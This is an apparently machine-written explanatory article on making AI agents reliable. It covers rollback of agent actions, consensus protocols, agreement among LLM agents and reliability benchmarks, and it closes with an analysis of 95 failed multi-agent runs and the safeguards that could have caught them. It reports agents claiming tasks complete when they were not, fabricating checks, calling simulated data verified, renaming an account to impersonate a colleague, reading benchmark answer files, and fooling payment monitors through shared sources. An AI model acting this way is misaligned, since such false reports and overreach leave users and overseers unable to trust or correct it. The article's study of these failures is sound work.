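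Safeguards that didn't use keys sometimes made things worse. Automatic retries by the software beneath the model lowered the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before the model could check. When another safeguard told the model that it would verify an action before any retry, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate with delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. Agents caused fewer duplicates on services with no way to look up past actions, because they usually asked the operator instead of relying on a lookup that could miss a recent action. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check for one.

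### Undoing what an agent has done

Databases group steps into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. Outside services rarely allow this, so programmers often rely on compensation, a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one. Compensation can fail too, and may not undo every effect. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, a 2025 system for agents, for asking a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, because the model may get them wrong.

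Undoing changes to an agent's own files is much easier. *Cordon* (2026) reports a typical rollback time of about four milliseconds. Its transactions also stopped unsafe runs early, which cut the amount of text the models processed by 24% to 28%. But few systems offer any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found it in only 27 of 435 works.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The system makes the reservations immediately but holds the email until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight fails, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

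The team tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with faults in 30% of the agent's calls to tools. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover or duplicate effects, while six alternatives completed 0% to 7%. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, completing 16 tasks. The two differed when the agent had to send an email in a task that would later fail.

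| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. The team built simplified versions of all the competing methods and tested at a fault rate of 30%, far higher than normal, so the results are better evidence of which mechanisms work than of how often agents would fail in practice.

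Atomix depends on developers labelling every action correctly, as the last row shows. It also can't guarantee an all-or-nothing result if a task includes two irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer and an email, because the email may fail after the transfer has gone through. In that case, Atomix stops and gives the operator a record of which action took effect and which failed.

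## How do machines agree when some of them fail or lie?

A payment service that records request keys avoids charging a customer twice, but the machine holding the records may crash. Operators therefore run copies of the service on several machines. The copies stay identical only if they carry out the same requests in the same order. Suppose an account holds 100 dollars, and a deposit of 50 and a withdrawal of 120 arrive at about the same time. A copy that handles the deposit first allows the withdrawal and ends with 30 dollars, while a copy that handles the withdrawal first refuses it and ends with 150.

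Choosing which request comes next is an example of consensus, in which several machines agree on one value even if some of them fail. The number of machines needed depends on whether a failed machine stops responding or sends false information.

### Two generals and a lost messenger

Some kinds of agreement are impossible if messages can be lost, even if every machine works. In a puzzle from the 1970s, two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes 11 o'clock. The second accepts, but can't know whether the reply got through, and so can't be sure that the first will attack. If the first general confirms the reply, he can't know whether the confirmation got through either.

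More messages don't help. Suppose some fixed exchange of messages worked, and take the shortest one that works. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The receiver must then attack either way too, or the sender might attack alone. The generals could therefore leave out the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. So no fixed exchange works.

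The shop that got no reply from the payment service was in the same position as the second general. Computer systems get around the problem by requiring only that every copy eventually hold the same record, not that all copies act at the same moment. Repeated sending can achieve this as long as some messages get through.

### When slow looks the same as stopped

Machines may be unable to guarantee agreement even when every message arrives. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered machines that must all choose 0 or all choose 1. In their model, every message arrives exactly once but may take any length of time, the machines have no synchronised clocks, and one machine may stop without notice. The paper proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions.

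In the proof, a position is undecided if both outcomes are still possible. Some starting position must be undecided. Otherwise, if we changed the starting values one machine at a time to get from a position that always leads to 0 to one that always leads to 1, some single change would switch the outcome. But if that machine stops before it sends anything, the others can't know its value, so the outcome can't depend on it. Fischer and colleagues also showed that from any undecided position, some order of delivering the messages leads to another undecided position. An unlucky series of delays can therefore keep the machines undecided forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

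Fischer, Lynch and Paterson noted that their theorem doesn't rule out consensus in practice. Real machines have clocks and can treat a long silence as a crash, though the silent machine may only be slow. A protocol that makes random choices can finish with probability 1. Designers usually ensure that bad timing can delay a decision but never produce two different ones.

### Five machines and two crashes

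Most systems require a majority of the machines, called a quorum, to support each decision. With five machines the quorum is three, so two can crash and the rest can carry on. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, because 3 + 3 is more than 5, and that machine can refuse to support a conflicting decision. If a broken cable cuts off two machines from the other three, the two stop accepting requests. Adding a sixth machine doesn't let the system tolerate a third crash, because the quorum rises to four. In general, 2f + 1 machines tolerate f crashes.

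The best-known protocol of this kind is Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which is notoriously hard to understand. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, presented a simpler one called Raft. When they taught both to 43 students, 33 did better on questions about Raft than on questions about Paxos.

In Raft, one server is the leader and puts all requests in order. It regularly sends the others a short heartbeat message. If a server receives no heartbeat for a randomly chosen time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, it asks the others to elect it leader. Each election starts a new numbered term, and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. A candidate needs votes from a majority of all the servers, so a term can't have two leaders. The random waiting times make it unlikely that several servers become candidates at the same time and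 split the vote.

Suppose server 1 leads a group of five and receives a request to deposit 50 dollars:

1. Server 1 adds the deposit to its log, a numbered list of requests, and sends the entry to the others.
2. Servers 2 and 3 store it and confirm. Servers 4 and 5 are slow and haven't received it yet.
3. Three of the five servers now have the entry, so it counts as committed. Server 1 carries out the deposit and tells the customer.
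4. Servers 1 and 2 crash.
5. Server 4 stops hearing heartbeats and asks for votes. Server 3 refuses because its own log is more up to date, so server 4 can get only two votes, its own and server 5's.
6. Server 3 asks for votes and wins all three. As leader, it copies the deposit to servers 4 and 5.

The deposit survives because any three servers that elect a leader must include at least one of the three that stored it, and that server won't vote for a candidate whose log is behind its own. If server 1 had crashed before any other server stored the deposit, the new leader would not have had it, but the customer would not have received a confirmation either and could have sent the request again.

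When server 1 restarts, it still has the old term number. The other servers reject any message with an old number, and server 1 steps down when it learns the new one. The program that replaced DynamoDB's newer address plan with an older one in October 2025 had checked only once, before it started, that its plan was current.

Raft is designed for servers that fail by stopping. If the leader has a defective processor that turns a deposit of 50 into 500 before the leader adds it to the log, the other servers store 500 and the group agrees on the wrong amount.

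### One liar among three

A faulty part may also give different answers to different machines. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), compared this to an army surrounding a city, in which some of the generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

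Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying.

| | Who is lying | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Lieutenant 2 | "attack", and a report of "retreat" | Lieutenant 1 attacks |
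| Case B | the commander, who gave the two lieutenants different orders | "attack", and a report of "retreat" | both lieutenants do the same thing |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same words in both cases, so any rule that makes him attack in case A also makes him attack in case B. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must always obey what he hears from the commander. In case B he hears "retreat", so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

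The impossibility extends to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a method that tolerated two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would still work. But three generals can't tolerate a traitor, so no such method exists. The same argument rules out any group of 3f or fewer generals with f traitors, so at least 3f + 1 are necessary.

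Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three orders he has received. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two correct orders and one false one, so both obey the commander. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and have the same three orders, so they make the same choice. With more traitors, the lieutenants must also report what others told them they had heard, and the number of messages rises quickly. Handling one traitor among four generals takes nine messages, two among seven takes 156, and three among ten takes 3,609.

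### What signatures change

Three generals can tolerate one traitor if they sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. Each lieutenant shows the other the signed order he received. If the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants know he is the traitor and can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues gave a signed protocol that works with any number of traitors.

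That protocol relies on noticing when a message is missing, which requires a limit on how long messages can take. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol designed to stay correct even if an attacker slows down the network. Without a time limit, tolerating f faulty machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines in total, even if messages are signed. With n machines, the system must be able to proceed after n − f replies, because the faulty ones may never answer. But the silent machines may just be slow, and f of the machines that did answer may be lying. The honest replies, at least n − 2f, must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

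| Faulty machines | Machines needed if they only crash | Quorum | Machines needed if they may lie | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Castro and Liskov's protocol has a leader, called the primary, and works as follows with four machines:

1. A client sends a request to the primary, which gives it a sequence number and sends it to the three backups.
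2. Each backup tells all the other machines which request it received under that number. A machine continues once it knows that three of the four, including the primary, have the same request.
3. Each machine announces that it has reached this point. When a machine has three such announcements, it carries out the request and replies.
4. The client accepts a result once two machines have returned it, because at most one is faulty.

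Any two groups of three machines out of four share at least two machines, and at least one of those is honest. An honest machine supports only one request per sequence number, so a lying primary can't get two requests accepted under the same number. If the primary stalls, the backups replace it, and the third step ensures that the order of requests survives the change.

The protocol's safety doesn't depend on timing, but its progress does, as the result by Fischer and colleagues requires. It was also fast enough to use. A file service built on it was only 3% slower on a standard test than an ordinary one with no copies.

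Like Paxos and Raft, Castro and Liskov's protocol needs deterministic copies, which produce the same result from the same requests. It also assumes that machines fail independently, so Castro and Liskov recommended giving each one a different version of the software, a different password and a different administrator. If all four machines run a program with the same bug, the bug counts as four faults. Experiments with student programs in the 1980s showed how often even separately written versions fail together.

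### Agreement is not truth

Consensus guarantees that the machines use the same value, even if that value is wrong. Lamport and colleagues gave the example of a missile defence system whose computers all read the same radar. A protocol can ensure that every computer uses the same reading, but if the radar is faulty, that reading will be meaningless. Guarding against this requires several radars, plus a consensus protocol so that the computers all use the same set of readings. Castro and Liskov likewise noted that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file, which every machine will then store.

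A group of servers can agree on a language model's answer without making it more likely to be right. If each server called the model separately, sampling or rounding could give them different answers, and they would no longer be identical copies. A designer can avoid this by calling the model once and recording its answer in the log as an input. The servers then stay identical, even if the answer is false.

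### Is a wrong answer a crash?

*The Six Sigma Agent*, from the company Lyzr, counts wrong answers as crash faults, so it needs 2f + 1 copies instead of 3f + 1. The paper argues that models don't try to defeat the vote and that different copies tend to make different mistakes.

A Byzantine fault doesn't require malice. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) uses traitors to describe malfunctioning components that give conflicting information. Unlike a crash, a Byzantine fault means the other machines can't trust every reply they get. If two of five Raft servers crash, the three that still answer are sound. But if two of five model calls return a wrong invoice total, all five answers arrive and nothing marks the wrong ones.

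The system can still manage with 2f + 1 copies because one trusted program collects all the answers, but that program must be able to wait for every copy. If one of three copies is slow and another is wrong, a program that can't wait has one right answer and one wrong answer, and it can't tell which is right.

A more serious problem is that the paper presents its reliability figures as results from three business uses, but its appendix calculates them from the formula for independent errors. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong 0.116% of the time. When the vote is unclear, the system adds copies, up to 13, and the paper reports an error rate of 3.4 per million, the "six sigma" standard from manufacturing. That would be about 14,700 times lower than the error rate of a single copy.

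The paper also reports an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. It gives a formula for correlated errors in which all the copies share one outcome in 8% of cases and are independent in the rest. The table compares the results in wrong answers per million.

| Copies | Reported | Formula, independent errors | Formula, correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 | 5,070 |
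| 9 | 80 | 33 | 4,030 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4,000 |

With a correlation of 0.08, adding copies beyond five barely lowers the error rate, which stays more than 1,000 times above the target. The paper states that 11 copies can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because its expression gives the share of cases in which errors must be independent, not the share in which they may be common. Solved correctly, the formula shows that 13 copies meet the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005, and that 11 copies miss it even if errors are fully independent.

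The rule for adding copies weakens the claim further. The published algorithm stops as soon as 60% of the answers match, so a wrong answer wins if it gets three of the first five votes. The paper's case studies don't fit this algorithm, because they describe the system adding copies after 3–2 splits. Disagreement was useful in one of those cases, where the copies split over whether a security report was "Critical" or "High", which prompted a person to review it.

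### Can groups of agents agree?

In the Six Sigma Agent, ordinary software counts the votes. Some developers instead let agents discuss a question until they agree, so the language models themselves have to carry out the agreement protocol.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this with a simple game. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In each round, the agents saw each other's proposals and reasons, proposed a number again, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and one of them had started with it. No number was better than any other, so they only had to agree.

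In 600 games without any malicious agent, the language-model agents succeeded in agreeing on a number 41.6% of the time. A conventional program could do this every time, for example by having each agent adopt the smallest number proposed in the first round. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of games, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present, although there were none, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

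Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, and success dropped sharply even with one. The malicious agents mostly kept the group from settling on a number before time ran out, and rarely got it to settle on a bad one. They did this even though they had to send everyone the same message and so couldn't use the commander's trick from case B. The study tested only one malicious strategy and two small models from one family, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The gap between the two models suggests that stronger ones would do better, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

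*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents following written instructions can fail to agree even when enough of them are honest to satisfy the 3f + 1 rule. The rule guarantees that a suitable protocol exists, but the agents may not invent it or follow it.

An earlier experiment, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), seems to show the opposite. It reports that on school mathematics problems, groups of language-model agents could cope with six malicious members out of seven, far beyond the one-third limit. But the two experiments measure different things. With only one honest agent, agreement among the honest agents is automatic, so the test is whether that agent gives the right answer. It can work through the problem and reject the others' false answers. In the number game, no calculation can show which number to choose, and the generals can check an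 order only against each other's reports.

Honest agents can also hurt a group if they are weak. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes weak but honest agents as "non-adversarial Byzantine", the opposite of the choice in *The Six Sigma Agent*, and measures the accuracy of strong and weak agents separately, before and after six rounds of discussion. Separate measurements are useful because an average could hide a case where the discussion helps the weak agents but misleads the strong ones.

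*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes two weaknesses of protocols in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote to accept or reject it. A quorum may accept a mediocre answer even when another agent has a better one, and several bad leaders in a row can cause long delays. The paper proposes that some agents all answer the question while others score every answer. It combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores can't move this point far. For single numbers it is the ordinary median. If five agents score an answer 7, 7, 8, 8 and 0, the average is 6 but the median is 7. The method needs an honest majority among the scoring agents, and it would still choose a wrong answer that the honest agents all overrate.

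## Where do AI agents fail, and which safeguards would have helped?

Agents can agree with each other and still get a task wrong, so developers also measure how often an agent succeeds. The usual measure is an average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 50% of runs. The first always completes the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while the second has an even chance on every task. An operator can give the first agent the tasks it handles well, but can't rely on the second for any task.

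### Success on every run

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that distinguishes these two agents. In this benchmark, an agent handles requests for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by a language model, changes records in a database and has to follow the company's rules. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information.

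The measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one run succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that worked. Over eight runs, the first agent above scores 50% on both measures, while the second scores 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8.

To estimate pass^8, a tester might run a task 20 times and see 18 successes. The chance that eight of those runs, picked at random, include neither failure is 12/20 × 11/19, or 35%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power gives 43%. This second method overestimates pass^8 on average, because a lucky sample raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

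GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only 2% in all eight. It therefore completed some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

Newer models have the same problem. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and software access requests. A run failed if the agent made a wrong, missing or extra change to the records. The table shows three of the results, from August 2026.

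| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average. Its lead over Qwen was modest on a single run but more than fourfold over 20 runs. Qwen completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but seldom completed the same task every time. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the database, and neither the agent's last message nor the validity of its actions reliably showed whether a run had succeeded.

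An agent can also make the same mistake every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning from patients' records, therefore separates the cases a system gets right in every run from those it gets wrong in every run. For example, a system that gives the same verdict in every run on 80% of cases may be right on 70% and wrong on 10%, and repeating the runs would never expose that 10%. The calculation excludes cases in which any run gave no gradeable verdict, so a system that often fails to give one may look better than it is.

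### Consistency, robustness and predictability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single success rate is not enough to measure an agent's reliability. Following practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, it scores agents separately on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, using twelve metrics.

The score for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes in five runs of the same task. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from ability. Other metrics compare the agent's actions, their order and their cost from run to run.

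Robustness is the agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The team made some tool calls fail, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded requests the way a hurried user might type them. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination, a separate metric, is the chance that a successful run has a higher confidence rating than a failed one, which would be 0.5 if the ratings were random.

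Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows why it helps to score different aspects of reliability separately. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the airline tasks. Its accuracy did not fall when tools failed (a score of 1.0), but rewording the requests lowered it by about 13%. Its score for discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, was 0.567. Its confidence was therefore almost no help in finding the runs that needed checking.

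Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Average accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

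The overall score has a narrow range partly because of how the team built it. They measured robustness against each agent's own normal accuracy, so a weak agent can score high, and an agent that fails every time counts as consistent. The individual scores are therefore more informative than the total.

Tests of agents are also prone to error. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26. On GAIA, the team found that agents could read a file containing the correct answers, and that some fetched copies of the answers directly from the web. The team blocked both before publishing its final results.

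### Do errors compound or cluster?

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that a long text from a language model should almost always contain a mistake. His argument assumes that each token has the same independent chance e of being wrong, so a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens carry almost no risk. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. If k of the n tokens are of this kind, the chance of a correct text is about

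(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e₁ is the error rate for these key tokens and e₂ the much lower rate for the rest. If all 1,000 tokens of a text had a 1% risk, it would be correct 0.004% of the time. If only 90 had that risk and the others one in 100,000, it would be correct 40% of the time. In this view, mistakes cluster, because a wrong key token leads the model to write a fluent continuation that fits the mistake.

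Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. Their argument is also about tokens in a text, and an agent's steps may behave differently.

Evidence suggests that one error by an agent makes the next more likely. In a study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues cite a programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since they cause both the first failure and the next. An experiment by Sinha and others is better evidence. They gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, inserted wrong results into the record of earlier steps, and found that later accuracy fell.

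What happens after an error may matter more than how often errors occur. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an agent's state is clean, contaminated or failed for good. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing. With no way to recover, about 11% of agents avoid failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that share rises to about 64%. The probabilities are invented, but the model shows how much an agent can gain from noticing and removing its mistakes.

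### The record of 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from two public collections to find out where failures begin. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, in which teams of agents answer questions that often require web research, and seven came from MAD. In 29 of the Who&When runs, an "orchestrator" agent directed a web surfer, a programmer and other agents. In the other 59, a manager agent assembled a group of experts for each question.

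A separate instance of the language model Claude annotated each run. It read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields. These covered the earliest fault that led to the failure, how the error spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, how the agents responded, and which safeguards could have detected the error and reached the affected state. A trial on 20 runs revealed 14 places where the form did not fit the records, so the team revised the form.

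The team had no second set of human annotations, so it compared its results with the existing human labels in Who&When. Those labels mark the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The annotator chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs and was within one step in 52. It placed the origin of the failure earlier in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. It placed the origin later in 11 runs. In most of those, the agents had repaired the mistake that the human label marked, and a different mistake caused the failure.

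This is moderate support at best. Runs by the groups of experts typically have only about nine steps, and two steps chosen at random from nine are within one step of each other 31% of the time. The comparison also covers only where the fault began, not the annotator's other judgements. Language models are often poor at this kind of work. On another collection, the best of six models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs.

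In Who&When, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically appeared much later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions despite adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have checked something it hadn't. In 11%, an agent misread or overlooked a result.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of these (88%), agents received the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of the 60, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of the remaining eight runs, and in the other no agent had seen it.

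An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by changing the plan or retrying. No response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the wrong information, so the same problem returned in another form.

These figures don't show how often agents recover in general, because the collections contain only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed the error and removed it would probably have succeeded and so been left out.

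Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. In the other four, the error had spread to shared information, which restoring one agent does not change.

### An answer that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues noticed in the records that many runs with an orchestrator ended after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. The team of agents stopped, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that none of them had written.

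The researchers searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When records for this pattern, so the search did not depend on the annotator. The crash occurred in 26 of the 58 runs with an orchestrator and in none of the other 126 runs. Of the 26 runs that crashed, 25 ended with an invented answer.

This is the agent equivalent of silent corruption, because ordinary software replaced a crash with something that looked like a result. It also misled the people who labelled the runs, who blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 cases, most often the web surfer. The simple fix is for the program to report a crash and give no answer when the agents stop early.

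### What a failure label leaves out

In 2025 Mert Cemri and others published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways that systems of several agents fail. It sorts them into three groups: problems with the system's specification or design, such as disobeying the task's instructions; problems between agents, such as withholding information; and problems with verification, such as stopping before the work is checked.

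Three people who applied MAST to 15 records agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the published dataset of 1,642 records.

Wang and colleagues also assigned MAST labels to their own runs, about three per run. They labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification". The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread result in four and defective instructions in two. A designer who knows only that verification failed can't tell whether the checker needed to look up a source, inspect the state of a file or reread the user's request. MAST is still quicker to apply and useful for counting each kind of failure. The same annotator produced both sets of labels, so this is not an independent test of MAST.

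### Which safeguards would have reached the errors

For each run, the annotator listed every safeguard that could have detected the error and reached the affected state, and chose the most direct one. The table shows eight of the eleven kinds.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the record | 70 (74%) | 11 |
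| Task conditions fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Beliefs checked again against the outside world | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Source recorded for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Checkpoint of the agent's state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Restoring the state would have been enough in 35 runs, but the checkpoint still scored low, probably because a checkpoint can't detect an error. Something else has to do that and choose which state to restore.

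An independent judge helps most if it reads evidence that the worker ignored. In one case, agents were repairing a fault in a plotting program. Their test opened a window that a person had to operate, and nobody did. The agent running the test still said the problem was solved, but added that the output was "just an example". The planning agent accepted the results and ended the task. A judge with access to the log would have seen that the test never took place.

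As with panels of models, a judge that relies on the worker's sources may repeat the worker's mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

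Fixed task conditions define what counts as success and what the agent may change. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the address of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A ban on changing user accounts would have prevented the renaming, checking the recipient would have caught the misdirected question, and a limit on identical turns would have ended the wait.

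There is some evidence that rechecking beliefs against the world helps agents. One recent system stores the state of the task outside the model and updates it only with facts confirmed in the environment. Its developers report better results on two benchmarks of computer work.

The evidence for the table as a whole is weaker, because nobody has rerun the 95 tasks with any of these safeguards in place. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often a judge would reject good work. Intervening can also do harm. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, the same recovery measure rescued some runs and disrupted others.

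Human review can also fail. In a study of 36 people overseeing a programming agent, participants missed silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific change.

The 95 runs provide no evidence on how to protect payments, emails or customer records, because the agents worked in closed test environments and caused no lasting effects outside them.
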